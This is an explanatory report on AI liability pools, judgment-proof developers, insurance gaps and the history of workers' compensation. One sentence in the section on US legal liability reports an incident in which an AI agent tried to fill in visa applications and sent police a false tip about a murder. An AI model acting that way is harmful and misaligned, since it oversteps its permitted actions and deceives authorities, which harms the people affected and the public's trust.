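# Could a liability pool funded by AI developers protect victims when a developer cannot pay?

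## What happens to victims and to safety when a liable company cannot pay

In a liability pool, several firms jointly pay for harm that one of them causes. Employers, nuclear plant operators and shipowners have long belonged to such pools, and some recent proposals would create one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case for a pool starts with the possibility that an AI system could help someone attack a power grid or make a dangerous pathogen, and that the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

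Without a pool, victims would depend mainly on tort law, which lets people who suffer harm claim money from whoever caused it. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the defendant owes damages for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Either rule can compensate victims, and both give defendants a reason to prevent harm.

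Both effects depend on the defendant having money. A company's shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so damages must come from the company's assets and insurance. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Some use the term only for defendants who own nothing, but the wider sense is more useful here because a company worth tens of billions of dollars can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

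### Victims as creditors

When a company becomes insolvent, people with damages claims are usually unsecured creditors. A bank that lent against a building has first claim on the building's value. Victims share what remains with suppliers, bondholders and other creditors without collateral. If the company owes these creditors $10 billion and has $2 billion left for them, each gets 20 cents on the dollar. Unlike bondholders, who chose to lend and could charge interest for the risk, people injured by the company's product did not choose to become its creditors.

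Asbestos litigation in the United States is the longest-running example of this. Johns-Manville, then the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The company was still solvent, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, a page by Motley Rice, a law firm whose members advise the trust that now pays the victims. But it could not know how many people would fall ill and sue in later years. The filing halted the lawsuits. According to a 2010 survey of asbestos trusts by the research institute RAND, the company then gave a new trust shares and insurance proceeds worth about $2.5 billion, and in return a court order barred asbestos victims from suing the reorganized company. From 1988 they could claim only from the trust.

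The trust began by promising to pay every claim in full, in order of arrival. *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (Lederer, 2005), Senate testimony by the trust's chief financial officer, reports that the bankruptcy plan had forecast 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, but more than 100,000 arrived within twelve months. In 1990 a court found that the trust could not pay everyone, and for the next five years it paid only people in urgent medical or financial need. It then resumed general payments at 10% of each claim's value, and cut the share to 5% in 2001 after another surge in claims. The share rose to 7.5% in 2008, with $334.5 million in back payments to about 225,000 earlier claimants, according to RAND. By 2025 it was down to 5.1%, according to Drugwatch, a consumer website.

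The trust's schedule, as listed by RAND, sets a standard value of $350,000 for mesothelioma, the most serious asbestos cancer. At 5.1%, a claimant would receive about $17,850. Most claims are for less severe conditions and bring far less. Motley Rice reports that the trust settled 13,572 claims in 2024 for about $49.5 million, an average of roughly $3,650.

The trust fell short because of the number of claims, not because it invested badly. Lederer testified that it had received about $2.2 billion in 1988, and by 2005 it had paid out $3.4 billion and still held $1.7 billion. In 1983 an epidemiologist, Alexander Walker, had forecast 45,000 claims, but he warned that the total could pass 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their X-rays also filed. They did, and by 2026 the trust had paid more than one million claimants. Victims of a sudden catastrophe would be easier to count than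 victims of a disease that takes decades to appear, but that would not increase the money available to them.

Manville's 5.1% is not the share of their losses that asbestos victims recover overall, because many worked with several companies' products and can claim from several trusts, as well as sue firms that remain solvent. RAND could not work out what a typical person receives in total, because public records do not link one claimant's payments across trusts. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 60 asbestos trusts in 2011, set up with about $37 billion between them. The share paid varies widely from trust to trust. Drugwatch lists one that paid 60% in 2025 and Kaiser Aluminum's at 10.6%, down from an initial 39.5%. The Celotex Asbestos Trust set its share at 7% in 2023, and the Leslie Controls Asbestos Personal Injury Trust set its share at 6.25% in 2025. Low shares are common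 even where a court has set money aside for the injured.

### Why the firm takes too little care

Victims' losses are only part of the problem, because a firm that cannot pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one. The standard analysis is Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by an economist at Harvard Law School. Suppose a firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss:

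x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a firm with assets *A* faces a different sum, because it can never pay more than it has:

x + p(x) × min(A, L)

The term min(*A*, *L*) is the smaller of *A* and *L*. If the firm's assets cover the loss, the two expressions are identical and the firm chooses the right level of care. If they do not, the firm acts as though the worst possible accident would cost only *A*. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm treats that prospect exactly like a liability of $30,000.

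Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. For $1 billion, it could cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%.

| | Without the spending | With the spending | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 2% | 1% | |
| Expected harm to society | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss to the developer | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

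The precaution would cost $1 billion and prevent $2 billion in harm to society. The developer would save only $0.5 billion, so it does not spend the money. It could make this choice without being reckless or mistaken about the risk. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer's assets exceeded $100 billion.

That threshold changes under negligence, because a firm that takes the care the law demands owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Suppose a court would treat the $1 billion as the minimum reasonable precaution. Spending it would then remove the developer's whole expected loss of $1 billion, rather than half of it, and any firm with more than $50 billion would find it worthwhile. This is Shavell's result that negligence can lead firms to take proper care even when they are too poor to respond to strict liability. But victims injured by a careful firm get nothing. The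 result also assumes that a court can tell what proper care would have been, which is difficult with a new technology.

The ranking of the two rules is less certain than the basic problem. Shavell treated care as effort that does not reduce the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) found that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence does. A firm heading for bankruptcy would have lost the money it spends on safety anyway, so precautions effectively cost it a little less. In the example here, this lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $100 billion to $99 billion.

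Limited assets also distort the decision whether to build a risky system. The developer that skips the precaution expects to lose $1 billion, so it will build a system worth $1.5 billion to it even though the expected harm to everyone is $4 billion. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A safety rule requiring the developer to spend the $1 billion on the precaution would solve the problem of too little care, but the developer would still expect to pay too little of the cost of launching the system.

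The firms that most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it voluntarily. Full cover for the careless developer would cost about $4 billion at a fair price, and $3 billion of that would cover harm the developer would otherwise not have to pay for. Shavell found that a risk-neutral firm would never buy such a policy, and that a risk-averse one would buy it only if its assets were large enough.

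A government could make insurance compulsory, but the effect on safety would depend on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions. If it can, it can charge $4 billion without them and $2 billion with them, and the developer will spend $1 billion on precautions to save $2 billion in premiums. If it cannot, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the result may be worse than no insurance. For example, an uninsured developer would take a precaution that also halves the risk but costs only $0.3 billion, because that would save $0.5 billion of its own money. A fully insured developer would not, because none of its own money is at stake. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the cost.

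*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares insurance with a rule that firms must hold a minimum level of assets. Such a rule keeps more of a firm's own money at stake, but it can exclude firms that should operate. The 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators willing to pay the $100,000.

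The model leaves out some reasons a firm might be careful, such as protecting its reputation. Managers may also fear prison, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the possible remedies. These concerns may well lead a real developer to spend more on precautions than the model predicts, but they don't compensate victims.

### Who pays into a pool, and when

Firms can share the cost of one another's accidents in several ways, which differ in who pays and when. The table includes ordinary insurance for comparison.

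| Arrangement | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insured firm, through premiums to an outside insurer | Before any harm |
| Mutual insurer | The firms it insures, which also own it | Before any harm; some mutuals can demand more after a bad year |
| Prefunded pool | All members | Before any harm |
| After-the-event assessment | All members, through a charge | Once one member has caused a loss |
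| Guaranty fund | An industry, often the insurers in a market | Before or after a member becomes insolvent, depending on the fund |

Real schemes mix these approaches. A mutual insurer may hold a modest reserve and charge its members for anything larger. Shavell mentions funds that some American states keep for people hurt in car accidents who cannot collect what a court has awarded them. In New Jersey, motor insurers contribute to the fund.

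A pool funded in advance has money on hand when victims need it, but only as much as its planners chose to collect, and the Manville trust's planners badly underestimated the need. An assessment after the loss can be as large as the loss requires, provided that the surviving members can pay it and do not delay it in court.

A pool's effect on safety depends on whether dangerous firms pay more than careful ones. In the earlier example of a $200 billion disaster, a pool with an exhaustion threshold would pay only once the responsible developer had nothing left. The developer would lose its $50 billion and the pool would cover the other $150 billion, the residual liability. If every member pays a fixed fee, the precaution still saves the developer $0.5 billion and costs it $1 billion, so the developer has no more financial reason to take it than before. The pool leaves victims far better off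 but does not reduce the risk of a disaster.

Risk-rated contributions, which depend on the danger each member poses, can change this. The pool's expected payout for this developer is $3 billion without the precaution and $1.5 billion with it. If the developer's contribution fell by that full $1.5 billion, its total saving would be $2 billion, the same as society's, and it would pay for the precaution. But if five members split the pool's costs evenly, the developer's contribution would fall by only $0.3 billion. Its total saving would be $0.8 billion, still too little to justify the precaution. Charging members only after an accident gives the firm that fails even less incentive to be careful, because by then it has no money left to contribute. It does give the other members a strong reason to monitor one another, if they can.

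Dropping the requirement that a developer exhaust its own assets before the pool pays would make matters worse. If the pool paid from the first dollar and charged flat fees, the developer would keep its $50 billion after a disaster and so lose its only incentive to prevent one.

### Large awards and empty pockets

A liability pool protects victims by paying when the responsible firm cannot, while a liability cap protects firms by setting a legal maximum on what a defendant must pay. People sometimes describe both as "limiting liability", but a law can provide either protection without the other, or trade one for the other, as workers' compensation did.

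Suppose the law caps liability at $50 billion for a developer with $500 billion in assets. The cap reduces what the precaution saves the developer from $2 billion to $0.5 billion, so the developer stops taking it. The developer now has the same incentives as a firm with only $50 billion, and if the accident happens, its victims lose $150 billion that it could have paid. Developers may have a fair argument that unlimited liability would drive useful products off the market, but that is no reason to think a cap would help victims collect from a bankrupt company.

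Three questions therefore apply to any scheme, whether it covers injured workers, oil spills or AI:

1. Do victims receive their money when the responsible firm fails?
2. Does that firm still have reason to be careful?
3. Who bears what the pool cannot cover?

When a liable company cannot pay, the loss may fall on the victims, the other members of the pool, or taxpayers, if a government has promised public money for the largest losses. If firms pay nothing for this government backstop, it gives them no more reason to prevent a disaster than bankruptcy does.

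## What frontier AI developers could pay today

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, comes close to the hypothetical $50 billion developer in the earlier example. It held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Other developers could pay much more or much less. Google and Meta can draw on profits from older businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have relied on investors' money, and many smaller developers have little profit or investor money.

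### Profits, cash and commitments

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Alphabet and Meta pay for their AI work mostly out of advertising revenue. In 2024 Alphabet made a net profit of about $100 billion and Meta about $62 billion, so either could have covered a $50 billion award with less than a year's earnings. A $200 billion award would be much harder to cover, but either company could borrow or pay over several years, because most of its income comes from products other than AI.

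However, victims can't always collect from a whole corporate group, because a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. If a separate subsidiary trained and released the model, victims would have to show that the parent was itself at fault, or that the two companies were not really separate. For example, if one of xAI's models caused a disaster, victims could collect from SpaceX's assets, such as its rockets and satellites, only if SpaceX itself owed the damages. A group could exploit this rule by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

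Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held far more cash than SpaceX even before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reported that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the share sale brought in another $81 billion. That would bring its cash to about $210 billion. A later news report, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), puts the proceeds above $100 billion.

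The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Very little of the loss was cash. Mowshowitz explains that it came from revaluing Anthropic's convertible notes as the share price rose. The company's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion.

But Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than it has. Ortutay reports that it has signed $900 billion in leases and other deals for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. It also has $6.2 billion in debt.

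These commitments could reduce what victims receive, because suppliers with broken contracts would also be unsecured creditors and would share the developer's remaining money with victims. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $200 billion left and owes its victims $200 billion. If its computing suppliers also lose $200 billion on their contracts, even after renting their machines to someone else, victims would receive 50 cents on the dollar. Without the suppliers' claims, the developer could have paid them in full.

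OpenAI depends much more on new money. It expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina reports that the company expects its revenue to triple next year, from $35 billion to about $105 billion, but that a company presentation in July showed a cash outflow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion from investors, which would cover less than six months of this year's expected shortfall. The major agencies have not given it a credit rating, so borrowing is expensive.

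In June OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). If OpenAI became insolvent without lenders, fewer creditors would compete with victims for its remaining assets. But it would have few physical assets to sell, since it rents most of the computers it uses.

SpaceX differs from both because it also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes its growing AI revenue partly to leasing out computers.

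| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | $0.57 billion loss | Mowshowitz; Dina |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $13.5 billion loss | Dina |
| SpaceX | $7.6 billion from AI | Profit for the whole company | Gerut |

Small developers are the most likely to be judgment-proof. Some modify open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and this takes far less money than training from scratch. The developer of an open-weight model earns nothing from most of the people who use it and cannot recall the copies, so the model could still cause harm after the developer has run out of money. Wealthy companies such as Meta have also released open-weight models, and they could pay much larger claims than small developers could.

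### Why a high valuation does not pay victims

In early December 2026 Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Dina. Neither company has that much money. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and investors own the shares. To turn its valuation into money for victims, a company would have to sell new shares after a disaster, at whatever price investors would then pay.

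Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion has little cash and owes victims $200 billion. If investors still believe in the business, it can sell $200 billion of new shares, and the old shareholders keep about 86% of the company. But if the disaster drives customers away, or a government orders the model offline, the business might be worth only $140 billion, and nobody would put in $200 billion to rescue it. The victims would have to share the $140 billion with the other creditors, if anyone would buy the business at that price.

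Even the better case would strain the market. Anthropic's $81 billion sale was the largest stock market debut in history, and OpenAI has had to give investors more time to commit $20 billion. Valuations can also fall quickly without a disaster. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two weeks later it was worth $350 billion less.

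A disaster at one developer would probably lower the value of the others, because investors would expect stricter rules and more lawsuits. This is a particular problem for a pool that charges its members after the event. The developers also do business with one another. Gerut lists reported deals with Anthropic and Google among the reasons that SpaceX's AI revenue has grown. If Anthropic failed, SpaceX could lose a customer at the same time as it had to pay Anthropic's victims.

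A high valuation is more useful for preventing harm than for compensating victims. In Shavell's model, a firm takes care according to how much it stands to lose, and the owners of a $1.4 trillion company stand to lose far more than its cash. But this incentive lasts only as long as the valuation does. A developer that is running out of money has less to lose, and may take risks to survive that it would have refused earlier.

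### The bankruptcy of Character.ai

No frontier AI developer is known to have gone bankrupt with victims' claims against it, but a smaller AI company has. Character.ai, which lets people chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The filing followed a wave of claims that the app had contributed to mental health problems and suicides among teenagers, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court it could not support the business because of its high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

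Investors once valued Character.AI at $1 billion (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million, or 2% of that, for a permanent license to the company's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026). The license is not exclusive, so the company can still sell the business, and the sale price will largely determine how much its creditors receive.

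Character.ai listed more than 200 creditors and other parties for the court to notify. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and users' privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such conditions may protect future users, but they don't add money for people already harmed, and they could lower the sale price.

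Character.ai is only a rough guide to how a frontier developer might fail. It is far smaller, and the families' lawsuits concern individual deaths and injuries rather than one catastrophe. But its costs, as well as its legal troubles, contributed to its failure. Victims may go unpaid because a company fails before their cases finish, even if their claims alone would not have bankrupted it.

### What insurance would add

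Insurance would add very little. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is 0.15% of a $200 billion disaster, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover that settlement, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026), and CSIS describes the company as paying it from its own funds.

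Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' funds for future settlements. This would set aside money the company would otherwise hold for other purposes. The money would help victims of a bankrupt developer only if it were held in a trust or a separate insurance company that other creditors could not reach.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' legal losses without limit. If Anthropic became insolvent, the holders of these indemnities could compete with victims for its assets.

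Insurers are meanwhile moving to exclude AI losses from the general policies that other businesses buy. Most of these policies predate the spread of generative AI, so they don't mention it and probably cover it. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to CSIS. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and many businesses will find out at their next renewal.

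These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. Suppose a hospital relies on a model that recommends a dangerous dose, and the injured patient sues. If the hospital's policy has such an exclusion, the hospital must pay out of its own funds. It may not be able to recover the money from the developer, because AI suppliers often cap what they owe their business customers. So the exclusions could reduce what victims can collect from parties other than the developer.

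Insurers have reasons for caution beyond a shortage of data. They normally rely on losses being independent, so that a fire in one building does not mean fires in thousands of others, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the insurer's ability to know what its customer is doing.

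Some insurers sell AI cover. The British insurer CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. But limits reach only $25–50 million per customer, so Anthropic's copyright settlement alone would have used up at least 30 such policies. The market may grow, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to do so after insurers began excluding cyberattacks from general policies in the late 1990s.

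### Whether a developer would owe anything

Victims can get none of this money under tort law unless a developer is liable, and it is not yet clear when American law would hold one liable. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately begun planning for a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid, the criminal probably could not pay for the damage, so victims would turn to the developer. They would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the blackout. The developer could answer that the criminal caused it, or that the utility should have had better defenses.

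Many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A shop that lost a week's sales in the blackout but suffered no injury or property damage might recover nothing, even if the developer was careless. Much of the cost of a long blackout would be purely financial losses like these.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who must pay for harm caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be. The developer and the user both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other. Legal experts also doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone accountable.

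The Trump administration has nevertheless chosen to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing law would work better than new safety rules, and President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its AI agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither action had much effect, so it is still unclear how the administration would make a developer compensate many victims.

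Interest in strict liability grew during the same weeks. Kahn warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push developers into competing with their own customers. A developer that must pay for harm its customers cause with a model has a reason to run the service itself.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that any state could adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that reaches any one of these thresholds:

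- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously. Lawsuits over individual deaths, as in the Character.ai cases, would normally fall below the thresholds, so those families would still depend on ordinary law.

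The bill would solve part of the subsidiary problem. A parent company with day-to-day control over a developer's AI work would count as a developer itself, while a passive investor would not. If one company trained a model and another modified it, victims could collect the full amount from either. That would help if one of them were bankrupt, but when a developer built its model alone, victims would have no second developer to collect from. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for reasonably foreseeable harm for five years after release, but a small company might not last that long.

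The bill does not require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or prove that they could pay damages, so victims would still not be compensated in full if a developer could not pay.

One clause might even reduce the money available. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the act. The bill's findings suggest that the clause is aimed at contracts that push liability onto business customers. But liability insurers also indemnify and defend companies, and the bill has no exception for insurance. Read literally, the clause would void a developer's cover for the disasters the bill is about, including cover from an insurer that the developers owned together. A state that wanted both strict liability and a pool would need to rewrite the clause.

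The unsettled law affects a pool as much as a single developer. A pool that pays only court judgments would pay nothing to the victims of a blackout if no court held a developer liable, however much money it had collected. Strict liability would remove much of that obstacle for the largest disasters. The pool could instead set its own rules for which harms it covers, as the Manville trust does with its schedule of diseases. Its members would then be paying for some harm for which none of them is legally liable, and they may not agree to that voluntarily.

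## What workers' compensation protected employers from

In the 1910s American employers agreed to workers' compensation, under which an employer pays injured workers a fixed share of their lost wages even when it was not legally at fault. In return, the workers cannot sue the employer. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states passed such laws.

Before workers' compensation, most injured workers received little, and there is much better evidence that employers feared ruinous jury awards than that such awards ruined them. This weakens one explanation of the new laws, which is that they saved employers from ruin by capping what they owed. If that explanation were right, workers' compensation would be a strong precedent for capping what AI developers owe.

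### Suing an employer before 1911

An injured worker had to prove that the employer's negligence had caused the accident. In principle, a worker who succeeded could recover all lost wages and medical costs, plus money for pain and suffering. But the employer could defeat the claim with any one of three defenses. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, a chapter of their economic history of these laws, give an example of each:

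- **Assumption of risk:** the worker knew of the danger and accepted it with the job. A steeplejack who tripped and fell off a steeple would probably get nothing.
- **Fellow servant:** another worker caused the accident. A miner hurt in a roof fall would probably get nothing if a coworker had propped the roof badly.
- **Contributory negligence:** the worker was careless too. A motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall would probably get nothing.

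The fellow-servant defense was an exception to the usual rule that employers are liable for their employees' carelessness. A railroad owed damages if a worker's carelessness injured a passenger, but not if it injured another railroad worker. Courts developed the exception only around 1840. *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021) suggests that the question had not come up before because groups of workers were more like families and settled such matters without going to court.

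*Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how this system handled the death of Jim Hurd, a Virginia coal miner killed in 1916 when slate fell on him in an entryway. The company was responsible for keeping that roof safe, so its lawyers expected to lose in court. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and the family settled for $2,500. In cases where the lawyers thought the company was not at fault, it paid nothing or settled for $100 or $200.

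Even families with good cases had reasons to settle. A lawyer would take a quarter to a third of the money, and a final decision could be years away. Witnesses often worked for the employer and feared losing their jobs if they testified. In Minnesota, 89% of fatal cases ended without going to court.

Court records give a poor picture of what most victims received. State commissions considering reform gave a better one because they tried to trace every death in an area. Fishback and Kantor combined seven early studies of workers killed on the job and found that 44.5% of the families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including families that got nothing, was 56% of a year's earnings.

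The average family recovered only about 3–6% of the lost wages, which were worth 10 to 20 years' earnings. The Manville trust's 5.1% is in the same range, but the main obstacles for these families were the rules of negligence and the cost of going to court. For 66% of the families in Pennsylvania, accident expenses exceeded what the employer paid.

Many of the unpaid families had no valid legal claim. Surveys of accident causes put the employer at fault in 0.2% to 47.8% of cases, so courts that applied the rules strictly would have left more than half of victims with nothing. Employers probably paid some weak claims to avoid legal costs or to keep good workers. The clearer failure is that families with strong claims also received far less than they had lost.

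### Fear of large awards

Large awards were rare, but Fishback writes in an overview for economic historians that they added to employers' fears. In three of four samples, less than 1% of families received more than four years' earnings, or roughly $2,000. In the fourth, from Minnesota, four of 45 families (8.8%) did. In another sample, three injured workers won court awards of $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000.

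An award of $8,000 was as much as 12 or 13 average workers earned in a year, so it could have ruined a small workshop without insurance. But Fishback and Kantor attribute employers' support for reform to uncertainty, insurance costs and friction with workers, not to bankruptcies caused by awards. The commissions' surveys were also unlikely to detect such bankruptcies, because a company that had closed would not have answered questions about its accidents, and a family it could not pay would have been counted only as unpaid. Some awards may have bankrupted employers, but these studies do not document it.

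Many states already limited the largest awards. Virginia and Minnesota capped damages for a death at $5,000, and Illinois at $10,000. In 1904 Ohio's legislature weakened the assumption-of-risk defense and in return capped damages at $5,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*). Employers could therefore obtain a cap without workers' compensation.

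Employers' costs were nevertheless rising because legislatures and courts were taking away their defenses. The number of states that limited at least one of the three defenses in ordinary industries rose from 7 in 1900 to 23 in 1911. In Washington State, the courts did the most to weaken these defenses. In 1905, the state's supreme court reasoned that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked the necessary safeguards, which left employers with little defense.

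Insurance rates in Washington rose from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll by 1910, even for a new plant with every safety device. The increase was steep, but a premium of 1.5% of payroll would not have bankrupted most firms. One insurer left the state after paying out twice what it had collected, but the others quickly adapted by raising their rates, and claims fell from 56% of premiums in 1902 to 30% in 1903.

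Insurance premiums rose more in Ohio, and the increase is harder to explain by higher payments to workers. After the state weakened all three employer defenses in 1910, payments to injured married men in the county around Cleveland rose by about 16%. A representative of the insurer Aetna testified that premiums had risen by 100–500%, and denied that insurers had lobbied for the law in order to charge more.

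Nationwide, total inflation-adjusted premiums for employers' liability and personal accident insurance rose about 3.5-fold between 1900 and 1911, partly because employers bought more insurance. Over the same years, workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490 as workers and employers tested the new rules.

Insurers paid injured workers only 25–40% of the premiums they collected for employers' liability, and the rest went to litigation, administration and profit. Unions also complained about this. The American Federation of Labor had long preferred to attack the three defenses, but in 1909 it began to support workers' compensation. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed it in 1911.

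Workers' compensation protected employers from a small chance of a very large award, in return for a moderate cost that they could predict. Employers who only wanted to pay less would have had little reason to agree to it. Fishback and Kantor (2000) estimate in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that payments to accident victims rose by 75–200% as a share of wages. In Wisconsin, employers paid about 25 cents in wage and medical benefits per $100 of payroll in 1906, and 82 cents in 1913 under the new law.

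### What each side gave up

Most state workers' compensation laws combined four rules. The employer owed compensation for any accident that arose out of the job, unless the worker had caused it deliberately or while drunk. A schedule set the amount, which was never more than about two-thirds of the worker's wage. This compensation was the exclusive remedy, so the worker could not sue the employer for more. The employer also had to buy insurance or prove that it could pay without it.

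New Jersey's 1911 law was a model for many others. If a worker died, his family received 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week, plus $100 for the funeral. For a man on the national average wage of $14.83 a week, this came to $6.67 a week for nearly six years. Fishback and Kantor value those payments at $1,840 at the time of death, or about 2.5 years of his earnings. Washington, New York and three other states paid more than five years' earnings.

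| Rule | Effect on workers | Effect on employers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without proof of fault | Paid even if nobody, or the worker, was careless | Liable for many more accidents |
| Fixed schedule | A predictable sum, but less than the full loss | A predictable sum, with no large awards |
| Exclusive remedy | No chance of higher damages | No lawsuits, even after their own carelessness |
| Duty to insure or prove solvency | Much better protection if the employer failed | The cost of insurance or a deposit |

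Most families were better off under the schedule. In surveys from 1915, only 2.9% of families of killed workers in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing. Fishback and Kantor compared the new benefits with what families had received before, and found that at most 15.5% of the Minnesota families would have done better under the old law. The figure was about 3% in Illinois and Pennsylvania. These families, whose employers had paid relatively large sums, lost the most from the cap.

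The schedule and the exclusive remedy protected employers, while the duty to insure protected workers from an employer's insolvency. Not every law capped damages. Arizona let an injured worker who had not been careless choose between the schedule and full damages, without proving that the employer was at fault. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in the *Arizona Employers' Liability Cases*, so the Constitution did not require a state to cap damages in return for payment without fault.

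Employers had tried to make a similar bargain privately, through contracts that promised workers benefits after any accident if they gave up the right to sue over it. Courts refused to enforce such contracts, partly because workers might give up the right for too little before they were hurt, and 28 states passed laws to the same effect. Employers could ask workers to give up a claim only after the accident, and only if the company had paid a significant share of the benefits.

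Few companies were interested on those terms. Of 461 company relief funds that a federal survey examined in 1908, only 140 received any money from the employer. Workers with weak claims would take the benefits, while those with strong claims could still refuse them and sue. A voluntary pool of AI developers would face the same problem. It could offer people money to drop their claims after a disaster, but people who had never dealt with the developers would not have given up their right to sue beforehand.

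### The Supreme Court and the duty to prove solvency

In 1911, New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory law because it made employers pay even when they were not at fault. Most states then made their laws voluntary for employers, but any employer that stayed out lost all three defenses in court, which made staying out costly. New York instead amended its constitution and passed another compulsory law in 1913.

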